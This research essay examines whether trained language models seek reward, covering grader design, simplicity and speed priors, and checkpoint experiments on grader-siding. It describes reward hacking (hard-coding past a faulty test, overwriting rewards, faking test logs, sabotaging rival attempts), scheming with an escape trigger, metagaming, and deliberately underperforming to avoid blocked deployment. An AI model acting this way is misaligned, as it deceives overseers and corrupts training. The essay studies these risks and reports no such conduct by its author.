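A pointer to reward is short only if the model has one concept for it to point to. In a training run, the single word "reward" could refer to several things that nearly always rise and fall together, and many graders combine separate scores.

### What the word could refer to

Suppose a model submits its `is_prime` function and receives a reward of 0.8. A model that wanted reward could want any of the things below, and there is a different way to cheat for each.

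| What "reward" refers to | How to get more of it without writing better code |
|---|---|
| The output of the scoring function | Return False for 7, so that a faulty test passes |
| The number stored in memory | Overwrite the number |
| The update to the weights | Do better than the other attempts that training compares this one with, or make them worse |
| The judgement of whoever grades | Add a comment that gives a reviewer a good impression of the code |

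The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* describes another possibility, in which an agent tampers with the inputs to its reward function so that the function receives the same information it would have if the agent had succeeded. A coding model could do this by faking the log of test results.

Reward and accuracy can diverge quickly when the model controls its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), researchers let a model's grades for its own work set its reward. Reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. When an outside evaluation set the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The model didn't need a concept of reward to do this, since a habit of giving itself full marks would produce the same result.

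Even without cheating, an answer's score doesn't by itself determine how training updates the weights. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If a model's four attempts score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the average is 0.875 and training makes the last answer less likely. If the other three score 0.5, training makes the answer that scored 0.8 more likely. A model that cared only about its answer's score would be indifferent to the other attempts, while one that cared about having that answer reinforced would prefer them to score badly.

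Redwood Research gives another example, in which a model finds a bug that lets it overwrite the reward used for the update. A model that wants that number to be high would use the bug even if the tests still failed and the logged reward stayed low, but a model that wants a high logged reward would have no reason to use it.

Carlsmith also points out in a footnote that developers may not train on every episode. A model could care about the reward it will actually receive, and so might try to get its episode chosen for training. Or it could care about the reward it would receive if the episode were chosen, which would give it no reason to interfere with the choice. He calls the subject "extremely messy" and would prefer experiments to more speculation.

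### Hubinger's objection

This ambiguity is partly why Hubinger doubted, in the 2022 talk he posted as evhub, that models would care literally about the reward signal. A model could think of the signal as the mathematical value of the reward function or as the state of some transistors, among other things. To pick out the transistors, a goal would have to specify which machine they are in and when to read them. He expected concepts about people to be simpler targets.

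He also argued that training would rule out the literal goal, because developers could change the bits in the computer while keeping the human instructions the same, and see which one the model followed. This second argument is weaker, because the update depends on the bits. If developers alter the stored number and then train on it, they reinforce whatever the altered number favours. To teach the model to ignore that number, they have to score the episode some other way, and the update then uses the new score.

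*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* makes this point more generally for an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. People send the agent a large reward to signal that something about the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that." This doesn't make the literal reading likely for a neural network, which may never arrive at it. But it means Hubinger's case has to rest on complexity, since the evidence from training can't rule out the literal reading.

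Concepts about people have a similar problem. In the same talk, Hubinger said a model might identify what it is supposed to do as what a certain human says, what the human in a certain chair says, or what Bob, the head of the company, says. These give the same instructions until Bob goes on holiday and someone else sits in his chair. Hubinger used the example to argue that a pointer to the developers' aim is hard to get right, because training penalises the model each time the pointer is wrong. A pointer to "whoever grades me" can go wrong in the same way.

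Hubinger doubted that models would want the reward number itself, but he found it fairly plausible that they would want a judge's approval. In a comment on a draft of Carlsmith's report, he wrote that a pointer to human approval is the most plausible form a reward-maximizing model would take. In 2022 it was natural to imagine the judge as a person. Many judges are now language models that apply a list of criteria, and their verdict is only one part of the score.

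### Graders made of several scores

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that research a question and write a report. The reward is

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

A language model checks the report against a list of criteria to produce the rubric score. The other terms reward the expected output structure, well-supported citations and sufficient use of search tools. Suppose each term runs from 0 to 1 and the rubric score counts for half the total. A report that meets 40% of the criteria and gets full marks on the other terms scores 0.7. A report that meets 90% of the criteria but gets 0.4 on each of the other terms scores 0.65, despite its much better content.

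Other graders use rules instead of a weighted sum. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents to behave safely and uses the rubric score only if the agent finishes within its token limit. An unfinished run gets −0.5. A finished run loses 0.6 if its final response contains no reasoning, because a model might otherwise skip reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety criteria. A finished run with a rubric score of 0 and no reasoning therefore gets −0.6, slightly less than an unfinished run.

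In *Learning on the Job* (2025), a correct answer earns 1, minus a length penalty that applies only to tasks from one dataset. A badly formatted answer gets −½, unless the model ran out of space, in which case it gets 0. The researchers made this exception to avoid discouraging the model from using all the space it had. The coding prompt asks for a program that "passes all tests", but the training grader runs only the first 20, so a model that followed the prompt literally would be aiming at a different set of tests from the one that determines its reward.

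The same answer can also have two scores. In training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) deducts up to 0.5 from the scores of long answers, starting at 4,096 tokens and reaching the full deduction at 8,192. An answer of 6,144 tokens loses 0.25. The validation scores used to check the model's progress leave out the deduction.

Criteria often change from prompt to prompt. *Autorubric* (2026) uses 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each, or about 3,000 yes-or-no questions in all. After a short run of reinforcement learning, the number of perfect scores on 81 held-out prompts rose from 21 to 30. This result comes from the best of ten checkpoints, so it may overstate the improvement. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while the model still failed some about content and facts. Training seems to have raised scores on the criteria that were easiest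 to improve, which could happen whether or not the model had any concept of a total score.

It can even be unclear who the grader is. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a separate judge to reproduce a strong model's verdicts, because having large models check dozens of criteria for every report was too expensive. This judge was the main source of reward. It gives one of three verdicts on each criterion, which the developers reduce to two so that partly meeting a criterion earns nothing. Each criterion has its own weight, which can be negative. "The judgement of whoever grades" could refer to this judge, to the model it imitates or to whoever wrote the criteria.

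Developers also revise their reward formulas when they don't like the result. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning on rubrics made a model's reasoning and answers much longer, and the model failed more often on criteria against making things up. Adding a penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to zero by 16,000 made the reasoning much shorter, but accuracy on the benchmark fell from 24.6 to 20.91. A model trained under both versions would have had two different rewards for the same task.

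### One formula with different weights

Suppose a developer scores answers with

reward = 0.6 × tests + 0.3 × preference − 0.1 × length

where "tests" is the share of tests passed, "preference" is a reward model's estimate between 0 and 1 of how much a person would like the answer, and "length" is the share of the token limit used. A user asks for `is_prime`, and one of the ten tests wrongly requires False for 7. The model can add a special case for 7 and pass every test, which gives 1 for tests, 0.3 for preference and 0.2 for length. Or it can write the correct function and explain the faulty test, which gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The developer uses the same three terms in other environments, but with different weights.

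| Environment | Weights (tests, preference, length) | Special case for 7 | Correct function with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for a customer | 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Coding competition | 0.9, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.905 | 0.835 |
| Tutoring | 0, 0.9, −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The honest answer scores highest in two of the three environments. Which answer scores highest also depends on details that the weights don't specify. For example, if the first environment gave credit for tests only when all of them passed, the honest answer would score 0.23 instead of 0.77, and the special case would score highest.

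A goal that spelled out this formula would be fairly long. A weight between −1 and 1, given to two decimal places, has 201 possible values and takes about 8 bits, so the three weights take 24 bits. Pointers to the three ingredients, at 16 bits each, take another 48, for a total of 72 bits. With a thousand environments, the goal could reuse the ingredients but would need new weights for each environment, so it would take about 24,000 bits, plus whatever was needed to identify the current environment.

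Even that goal would be incomplete, because "tests" stands for different tests in each task. If each test takes 100 bits to describe and each task has ten tests, one task takes 1,000 bits and an environment with a thousand tasks takes a million bits. Spelling out "preference" would mean including the whole reward model.

"Whatever scores this answer" avoids all this. It takes a single 16-bit pointer if the model has that concept, and it applies to every environment without change.

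### Describing a thing by its role

The formula describes reward by its contents, while "whatever scores this answer" describes it by its role. Similarly, someone can promise to work with whoever wins the next election without knowing who that will be. The promise is short and holds whatever the result, but the person has to learn the result before acting on it. Someone who promises to work with a named candidate can act without knowing the result, but that candidate may lose.

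Similarly, "whatever scores this answer" doesn't specify which version of `is_prime` to submit. The model must first work out whether it is in an environment like the competition or one like the customer's. If the three environments are equally likely, telling them apart takes about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of evidence. The model also needs to know how each environment weighs the parts. So describing the reward by its role moves the formula's complexity out of the goal and into what the model knows and has to infer, which takes computation on every task.

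A defender of the simplicity argument can reply that knowledge of the grader adds no description length, because it belongs to the world model that every candidate shares. This is reasonable for general knowledge, such as that coding tasks usually come with tests. It is less convincing for the weights in a company's private graders, which pretraining text is unlikely to contain and which are of little use to an intent-follower. If a reward-seeker has to learn those weights, its world model is longer than the intent-follower's, and comparing only the goals understates the reward-seeker's total length.

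The extra length is probably well below 24,000 bits, though, because a reward-seeker doesn't need the exact weights, only enough information to choose the better answer. To choose between the two versions of the function in the example, it only needs to know whether passing the last test gains more than the special case loses on preference. That is one yes-or-no fact per environment, so a thousand environments would need about 1,000 bits. General knowledge about how developers build graders would reduce that further, since the model could guess many of these facts.

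"What the user wants" is also short because it describes something by its role, though it covers every request anyone might make. Someone who calls reward complicated because its formula is long would have to call the user's intent complicated too. But the model can work out the user's intent more easily, because the prompt nearly always contains the user's request and seldom contains the weights in the scoring formula.

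Carlsmith gives an example that separates the two kinds of goal. A model trained in 2023 might learn to want whatever the 2023 reward process would score highly, and keep wanting it in 2024. Another might learn to want a high score from whatever process actually evaluates it. He thinks the second goal is more likely, because continued training in 2024 would work against a model still aiming at the 2023 process. The second goal also gives a model more reason to predict its grader and perhaps manipulate it.

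Training on many environments at once should have the same effect. A model that always optimized for the competition's weights would lose 0.10 on the customer's version of the task by submitting the special case. It would do better with a separate set of weights for each environment or with a goal defined by role. But if a developer used one formula for everything, a model that wanted high scores from that formula would earn the same reward as one that wanted high scores from whatever formula was in use.

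This also avoids a difficulty that Carlsmith found in Hubinger's distinction between the Jesus model, whose weights contain the aim itself, and the Luther model, which has a pointer to it. Carlsmith couldn't see a clear difference, because a model that values gold coins could also be using a pointer to the gold coins in its world model. A goal defined by its contents and one defined by its role can both be pointers, but they differ in whether what the model pursues changes when the grader does.

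Once the model leaves training, there may be nothing scoring its answers, in which case "whatever scores this answer" refers to nothing. The goal might then become more hypothetical, such as what a typical evaluator would think, which Carlsmith calls a "platonic" reward process. Redwood Research also allows for a looser motive, a "heuristic sense of scoring well on the task". A model could acquire that sense by averaging over thousands of graders, and it would work without a real score. But it would consist mostly of specific features, such as passing tests and tidy formatting, so the model would be slow to adjust to an unusual grader.

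### Is the grader a natural concept?

Højmark and colleagues are more optimistic than Hubinger about the concept. They argue that the grader, the user and the developer are "natural abstractions", categories that any capable model has strong reason to form because of its situation. The user talks to the model, the grader assigns its reward, and the developer trains it. They expect these concepts to become sharper as models improve. They contrast them with an invented EU law about coding style, which has no natural place in a model's situation.

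These definitions all identify the "grader" by its role. It can be a reward model during training, an evaluation script during testing or a monitor that watches the model in use. A model could recognise that role without knowing any of the formulas.

This answers part of Hubinger's objection. A grader judges work, unlike a value in transistors, and the text that models learn from describes many examiners, editors and inspectors. Models trained with reinforcement learning also get a lot of practice guessing what a checker will accept.

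Even a natural concept may not match the researchers' version of it. Højmark and colleagues test models by training them on synthetic documents about graders, and they say it is unclear how closely the concepts in those documents must match the model's own. They speculate that matching might get easier as models grow, because larger models tend to form more general representations. But heavy reinforcement learning could also reshape a model's concepts into ones that ordinary text describes poorly. The models changed their behaviour in response to the documents, and the researchers take this as some evidence that the match is good enough. However, the documents describe only automatic graders for code, so a model could respond to them with a concept that covers only coding.

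### One concept or several

A model could have one concept of its grader, or separate concepts for the parts that run the tests, read the report and rate the chat. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained on human ratings may be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, while one trained on coding tests may be most aware of it in code. Either pattern could come from separate concepts, or from one concept that comes to mind more easily in some situations.

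Probes alone can't settle this, because a probe trained to detect thoughts about the grader in coding might work on research reports only because both kinds of prompt contain phrases typical of tests. Changing the model's activations gives better evidence. Researchers could take four kinds of task, such as code with tests, maths with an answer key, reports with a rubric and chat with a reward model. For each, they would look for a direction in the activations whose removal makes the model's answers depend less on what it believes the grader rewards. They would then test the effect of removing each direction on all four kinds of task.

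If the model has one concept, removing the direction found in coding should affect reports nearly as much as removing the direction found in reports. If its concepts are local, only the four matching combinations should have much effect. The researchers would need to remove random directions of the same size for comparison, since almost any large change can disrupt a model. They would also have to check that removing the original directions doesn't weaken the model's attention to the user just as much. If it did, the model might have only a general concept of what others expect from it, and no separate one for the grader.

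The results could easily fall in between, as they did for Li and colleagues, who found similar directions for two kinds of bad advice but not for insecure code. For example, a model might have one concept for graders that run code and another for graders that read prose.

Another test would be to teach a model that users prefer long answers but graders have started deducting points for them, without saying which graders. A reward-seeker with one general concept of reward should shorten its answers to every kind of task. One with local concepts might shorten its code but keep writing long reports. As a check, researchers could teach the same fact about coding graders alone, since a model with a general concept should still be able to learn that some graders differ.

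The number of concepts matters little for description length. Five local pointers take 80 bits and one general pointer takes 16, and the 64-bit difference is small compared with the knowledge needed to fill in any of them. The number matters more for how the model handles unfamiliar tasks. "Get high reward" is appealing as a goal because it applies to tasks the model has never seen. A model with five local concepts would have no such goal to apply when it encountered a sixth kind of grader, and would have to fall back on its habits or on what the user had asked for.

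## The cost of working out what the grader rewards

A goal like "get a high score from whatever scores this answer" is short because it leaves out what the grader rewards. The model has to work that out on each task, and description length doesn't include that work. If training also favours models that need less computation (speed bias), it could favour a longer goal that takes less computation to follow.

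### Short to store, slow to run

A network's weights stay the same between requests, but its activations and any reasoning it writes out last only as long as the task. A reward-seeker asked to write `is_prime` can keep its 16-bit pointer in the weights, but for each request it has to infer again whether the tests decide the score and whether anyone will read the code.

Hubinger relied on this distinction in the talk he posted as evhub. An audience member suggested that a schemer must be more complex than other models, because it has its own goals and also has to model the training process. Hubinger replied that it isn't more complex but "has to spend strictly more compute", because, as he later told Kirk, it works out what the developers want each time instead of storing it. He thought a model that already wants the right thing would be fastest, and a model with a pointer might be slightly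 slower, since it has to find what the pointer refers to. A schemer would be slower still, because it first has to reason that its long-term goal requires it to do well in training.

A reward-seeker is most like the model with a pointer, though figuring out what a hidden grader rewards may take more than a slight effort. A schemer aims for the same score, so it has to do that work as well as its own planning. The work of figuring out the grader can therefore count against a reward-seeker only when it is compared with an intent-follower, an instruction-follower or a patchwork of habits.

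### One scale for length and time

Comparing a short, slow program with a long, fast one takes an exchange rate between bits and time. Levin's cost, which comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, supplies one:

cost = length of the program in bits + log₂(running time)

Doubling the running time adds 1 to the logarithm, so it costs as much as one extra bit of length.

A speed prior turns this kind of cost into a probability. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed the original one because the standard prior, which weighs programs by length alone, gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, built a variant directly on Levin's cost, in which each program has the weight

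2^(−length) / running time.

They also showed that Schmidhuber's version amounts, up to a constant factor, to 2^(−2 × length) / running time, so adding one bit to a program reduces its weight as much as making it run four times as long.

The two versions can rank programs differently. Suppose one program has 1,000 bits and runs for 2²⁰ steps (about a million), and another has 1,010 bits and runs for 32 steps. Levin's cost is 1,020 for the first and 1,015 for the second, which favors the fast program by 5 bits. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, which gives 2,020 for the first and 2,025 for the second and favors the slow program by 5 bits.

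Both priors penalize running time so lightly that a few extra steps of reasoning make little difference. In the earlier toy figures, a schemer's goal was 9 bits shorter than the reward-seeker's. The schemer could run up to 512 times as long as the reward-seeker before losing that advantage on Levin's cost, and about 262,000 times as long on Schmidhuber's.

The penalty for this extra reasoning also depends on whether one adds up the time before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens (word fragments) in each of 10,000 episodes, and reasoning about the grader adds 500 tokens each time. The total running time rises by 10%, which adds a penalty of log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits, for all of training. Taking the logarithm separately for each episode would add that penalty 10,000 times, for a total of about 1,375 bits. That nearly cancels the 1,409 bits that the intent-follower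 needs to list its exceptions when the grader is wrong in 2% of episodes.

Levin's definition uses the total. I know of no good reason to think gradient descent follows either rule. Filan and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and their prior takes impractically long to compute exactly. The priors are useful mainly for showing how much the claim that "speed matters" leaves unspecified.

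### Paying by the token

Developers who want shorter output usually subtract something from the reward for each token, or for each token past some limit, rather than use a speed prior. This per-token penalty behaves very differently from Levin's penalty, as the figures for 500 tokens of reasoning about the grader show.

| Length of the answer without that reasoning | Levin's cost of 500 more tokens | Penalty at 0.0001 per token |
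|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1 bit | 0.05 reward |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.14 bits | 0.05 reward |
| 50,000 tokens | 0.014 bits | 0.05 reward |

Suppose the grader and the user disagree in 2% of episodes, and siding with the grader there earns one extra point. Reasoning about the grader pays when

chance of a conflict × points gained > extra tokens × price per token.

A model that reasons about its grader in every episode gains 0.02 on average but loses 0.05 for the extra tokens, so it does worse than an intent-follower that never thinks about the grader. It would break even if the reasoning took 200 tokens, or if conflicts came up in 5% of episodes.

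The model can also reason about what the grader rewards only in episodes that look suspicious. A failing test that contradicts the request is an obvious warning sign. The table below assumes that warning signs appear in 5% of episodes, and that 1.8% of all episodes contain this familiar kind of conflict.

| What the model does | Average cost | Average gain | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the grader in every episode | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
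| Reasons only at warning signs, which catch every conflict | 0.0025 | 0.02 | +0.0175 |
| Reasons only at warning signs, which catch half the conflicts | 0.0025 | 0.01 | +0.0075 |
| Never reasons, but has the habit "if a test contradicts the request, satisfy the test" | 0 | 0.018 | +0.018 |

The habit does slightly better than the best version of selective reasoning. Once a model has the habit, reasoning about the other suspicious episodes (3.2% of the total) gains 0.002 and loses 0.0016 to the token penalty, for a net gain of 0.0004. So a token penalty doesn't necessarily keep a model following intent, because it can favour an intent-follower with one bad habit over a model that thinks hard about its grader.

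A penalty of 0.0001 per token is plausible. The length penalties in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Learning to Learn from Context* both come to about 0.00012 per token if they rise at a constant rate, but they apply only past a limit. Under either one, a model that would have finished in 3,500 tokens can use 500 more to reason about its grader without any penalty, while a model already past the limit would lose about 0.06 in reward.

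A length penalty also misses any computation that the model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them. Hubinger made a similar point about schemers in 2022, warning that each pass through the network could still be deceptive whatever the written reasoning looked like. A length penalty might therefore teach a model to reach the same conclusion without writing out the reasoning. That would still use some of the network's limited capacity, but the penalty wouldn't measure it.

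### The 2022 argument that speed disfavours deception

Work on speed bias has mostly been about schemers. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay from 2022, compares three simple programs that would all perform well in training:

- The honest program stores a way of finding a good stand-in for what the current environment rewards, and pursues that.
- The slow schemer stores only the simplest possible goal. In every episode it reasons that it should do well in training, works out what doing well means here, and does it.
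- The fast schemer is the honest program with an added check for whether it has left training, and a second goal to pursue if it has. The check could be whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a number too large for today's computers to factor.

The fast schemer is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest program, so the honest program is favored over it. The slow schemer may well be shorter than the honest program, but it is certainly slower. Whether the slow schemer or the honest program is favored depends on whether the penalty is larger for storing a fact or for deriving it again in every episode.

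The essay tentatively suggests that storing a fact takes fewer resources than deriving it by search, because search means considering several wrong candidates. Its evidence is chess programs, where matching a few years of improvement in the rules of thumb by searching longer would take an exponential increase in computing power. The essay acknowledges that this intuition is vague. Chess is also far removed from the question of whether a network would store a goal or infer it.

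The practical proposal is to start training with very little thinking time and increase it gradually until the model performs well. At the shortest time that is enough for good performance, the honest program should succeed, while the schemer should run out of time because it has to do the same work and more. This could also work against reward-seekers, but only if the developer stops early. If the grader is wrong in 2% of episodes, an intent-follower gets 98% of the maximum reward. A developer who keeps adding time to get the last 2% gives the model the time it needs to think about the grader.

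Hubinger, who discussed the essay with its author, thinks that a strong speed bias would make models worse. His main evidence is double descent. As a network gets larger, its errors on new data fall, then rise to a peak around the size at which it can only just fit its training data, then fall again. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be near that peak. He also argues that patterns in the world tend to be simple rather than quick to compute. The author answers that a moderate speed bias probably does little harm and saves computing power, which developers can use for more training episodes. I find that reply reasonable. Double descent is also weak evidence about reasoning length, since it concerns the size of a network and not how long it thinks before answering.

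A commenter on the essay imagined an agent trained to guard diamonds. The agent learns that its trainers judge it through cameras, and it would fool the cameras if it could. The author agreed that the argument doesn't apply to this agent, which has no secret goal to reason back from and pursues something close to what training rewards. The agent is also very nearly a reward-seeker. The 2022 argument is therefore a reason to expect fewer schemers, but it barely applies to reward-seekers.

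Another commenter said that a pure speed bias would produce a lookup table of the training data, and the author agreed that a bias that extreme is useless. A lookup table is the extreme case of a patchwork of heuristics. If speed bias pushes a model towards anything other than honesty, it is probably towards such a patchwork.

### How large the cost is

Carlsmith tried to compare the extra computation that scheming requires with the parameters saved by having a simpler goal. He imagined a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input, and supposed that a schemer uses at least ten of them to decide to do well in training, which is about 0.1% of the computation. His generous estimate for storing a concept like honesty is a million parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001% of the network. The extra computation is a thousand times larger as a share, and he thinks it probably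 outweighs the saving.

He acknowledges that the calculation is imprecise. A model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, which would add almost no time, or it might remember the conclusion from an earlier episode. He also separates deciding to scheme, which he thinks probably takes little reasoning, from checking whether the moment has come to escape. In a closely monitored setting full of traps, checking could be hard, and the schemer would have to do it repeatedly.

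The same method suggests that a reward-seeker's extra reasoning matters far more than any difference in parameters. Five hundred tokens in an answer of 5,500 are about 9% of the computation, while a pointer to reward and a pointer to the user's wishes differ by at most 50 parameters out of a trillion. But Carlsmith's schemer gets no reward in training for its extra steps, whereas the reward-seeker's reasoning sometimes earns points, so the extra computation has to be weighed against that gain, as in the token example.

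He adds that other factors could outweigh both effects. How much room a developer gives the model to reason, or how early the developer stops training, might matter more than 0.1% of the computation. This is a fair caution about any small bias, including the saving from a shorter goal, which is where the argument for reward-seeking began.

### The user's wishes take work too

The figure of 500 tokens is an overestimate if an intent-follower has to do some of the same reasoning. If a customer asks for `is_prime` without saying how fast it should run, both models have to guess, and they will probably guess the same way. Suppose that this takes 300 tokens, and that a reward-seeker then spends another 100 checking whether the grader might differ from the user. Only those extra 100 tokens put the reward-seeker at a disadvantage. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, they lower its reward by 0.01,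 which is less than the 0.02 it gains from a grader that is wrong in 2% of episodes.

A similar point came up in the comments on the 2022 essay. A commenter argued that a capable schemer would need almost nothing extra to work out what people want, since it needs that ability to do anything well. The author replied that an honest model could then do the same, with a goal such as "do whatever people here seem to want". In his or her example, two customer-service chatbots both have to notice that customers want politeness, but the one that wants paperclips also has to reason its way to caring about that.

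When a request is vague and the tests are visible, working out how to pass the tests can be easier than working out what the user wants. With the faulty test for the number 7, a reward-seeker adds one line to pass it. The intent-follower has to reread the request, decide that the test is wrong and write an explanation, which might take a few hundred tokens. Under a token penalty, it loses a point for failing the test and a little more for the explanation.

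The intent-follower has an advantage when graders are hidden or complicated. A commenter on *models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggested that coding agents may be trained on prompts that look like ordinary use but are graded by rubrics that are hard to guess. If a model can't tell what such a grader rewards, doing something reasonable for the user may be the easiest way to score well. The commenter thinks models may lie on a spectrum from open reward-chasing to this kind of good behaviour. If so, a developer could push models towards good behaviour by making graders hard to predict, provided that the graders still reward good work, since a grader that is both unpredictable and often wrong would only teach noise.

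### Models with room to think

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents can work for far longer. In a task of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens of reasoning about the grader make up half a percent of the total. Unless the developer penalizes the model for each token, this reasoning is a tiny burden.

Some models have reasoned far more than that. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a late version of o3 that reasoned at great length in nearly any interaction, sometimes about what its testers would want it to think they wanted. If there was pressure to be brief, it didn't prevent this.

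Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied "metagaming", their term for reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. It became more common during part of o3's reinforcement learning. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify logs, the share of transcripts with such reasoning rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant. The model was apparently using some of its reasoning to think about the grader instead of reasoning for longer. That wouldn't increase a token penalty, but it would leave less room for the task itself. The share of transcripts is also a poor measure of effort, since a transcript with one sentence about the grader counts as much as one with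 ten pages.

Another of their tests is more relevant to selective reasoning. They told the model that a score above a threshold would block its deployment or, in a second version, that a score below it would. During training, various measures of whether the model was thinking about being evaluated rose significantly, but only in the first version, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose. This fits a model that thinks about oversight when something depends on it, though the two prompts also differ in how suspicious they look.

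In samples of real use, the two researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT responses. The rates come from different models and can't be compared. At rates this low, the share of tokens spent on metagaming must be negligible, but the rates include only metagaming that the models wrote down.

None of these tests varied the penalty on reasoning. To find out whether it matters, developers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same slightly faulty grader, using token penalties of 0, 0.00005, 0.0001 and 0.0002. If pressure to reason briefly hinders reward-seeking, the copies with higher penalties should exploit the grader's faults less often. If they exploit them just as often but write less about the grader, the penalty has only made the reasoning shorter or unwritten.

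### When reasoning turns into habit

A model doesn't have to repeat reasoning whose conclusion never changes. Suppose an environment has 1,000 episodes, and its grader always rewards passing the tests over everything else. Working this out in every episode takes 500,000 tokens in total, which lowers total reward by 50 points if the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Storing the conclusion takes about one bit, plus whatever the model needs to recognise the environment. Training should favour storing it, because an attempt that skips this reasoning earns the same score with fewer tokens.

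An agent can store what it learns about its grader in notes as well as in weights. If its memory lasts between tasks, it could spend 500 tokens working out its grader once, write down the answer, and spend 20 tokens reading it in each of the next 100 episodes. That averages 25 tokens per episode, which lowers reward by 0.0025. The 2022 essay accepts that this kind of memory could remove the speed penalty altogether and recommends avoiding it in training. Carlsmith notes that a stored conclusion starts to look like something in the weights and takes up space in the same way, so the agent saves time but adds to the description length.

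Caching changes the reward-seeker more than the schemer. A schemer that stores "do well in training" still has its other goal, unless training removes that goal. A reward-seeker that stores the right answer for every kind of grader has no further use for its general goal. In familiar environments it behaves like a patchwork of heuristics, and "reward-seeker" and "patchwork of heuristics" may be two descriptions of the same network. By the definition Højmark and colleagues use, it is no longer a reward-seeker there, because its behaviour doesn't depend on what it believes about the grader.

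The dispute over *models may behave differently in graded episodes* is partly about how far this has already gone. The post's author complains that Claude Opus tries to look successful even when the user plainly dislikes it, and that the model readily agrees the user dislikes it and then does it again. The author reads this as a reflex left over from training, since a model pursuing anyone's approval would adjust. A critic in the comments replied that o3 checkpoints do adapt to what they believe their grader rewards. The author already accepted that, and thinks what people see depends on the context.

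Both views could be true of the same model. It could rely on stored habits for the graders it has met thousands of times and reason about the grader only when it meets a new one. On ordinary coding tasks, such a model would look like a patchwork of habits even if someone changed its beliefs about the grader, because its habits don't depend on those beliefs. Its reward-seeking would be more likely to show on an unfamiliar task where no habit applies and a wrong guess about the grader would lose a lot of reward.

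## What experiments on trained models show

A reward-seeker's behaviour, unlike a habit, depends on its beliefs about the grader, so researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing those beliefs and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Højmark and colleagues tried this in July 2026 on training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 and on several open-weight models, in what is probably the most direct test so far of whether reinforcement learning makes a model more responsive to what it thinks its grader wants.

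### Changing a model's beliefs

The experiments used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and style guides set in a world where some claim is true. The model under study then trains to predict this text, much as it did in pretraining, and comes to treat the claim as true.

The claims concerned three matters of Python style on which there is no right answer: two ways of building a list (a compact "comprehension" or an explicit loop), single or double quotation marks, and whether code handles errors itself or stops when it hits one. A model has little reason to switch quotation marks except to please someone. The documents assigned these preferences to four parties:

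- the automatic grader that scores the model's code in training
- the users of coding assistants
- OpenAI's leadership, standing in for the developer
- EU law, in the form of an invented regulation that the researchers expected to matter least

For each pair of parties and each style, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model. For example, in one copy's documents, the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single quotes, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each copy was trained on about 9,200 documents, half about each party, with the amount of text matched. The documents describe only what the parties prefer, because a model trained on descriptions of other AI models using double quotes might simply imitate them.

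Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often each used double quotes:

gap = log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers them − log-odds of double quotes when the grader prefers single quotes

The log-odds of a rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap in log-odds between rates of 90% and 50% is 2.2. Between 99% and 90% it is 2.4, even though the rates differ by only 9 points instead of 40, because log-odds account for how little room a rate near 100% has to rise. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A gap of zero could mean the two parties influence it equally or that neither does.

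### Why the documents give two parties opposite preferences

An earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preference, failed when the researchers tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. The models' behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about the invented EU regulation, which favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions.

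An intent-follower could make the same kind of inference. If the grader rewards double quotes, it could reasonably guess that users like them too, so a model that switches to double quotes might be trying to serve the user. Documents that attribute the opposite preference to users rule out this explanation.

Stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt would have been much easier. Højmark and colleagues tried this as well, and both the early and the late o3 checkpoints sided with the grader. But the method didn't rank the checkpoints consistently, and under some prompt layouts the early checkpoint had the larger gap. With GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, adding one line that hinted at a hidden bug changed two of the gaps from +19 and +40 percentage points to −9 and −5. In some transcripts, the model recognised the conflict as a test and chose against the grader for that reason.

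The two methods therefore disagree about whether reward-seeking grew between the checkpoints. The researchers trust the documents more, partly because those results match the growth they expected. They think the later checkpoint's longer reasoning about tests distorts its answers to explicit prompts, and they found that this checkpoint follows ordinary instructions less well. Both points are plausible, but the researchers concede that the signs of reward-seeking in the transcripts fit either account.

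### Checking the method on models with known aims

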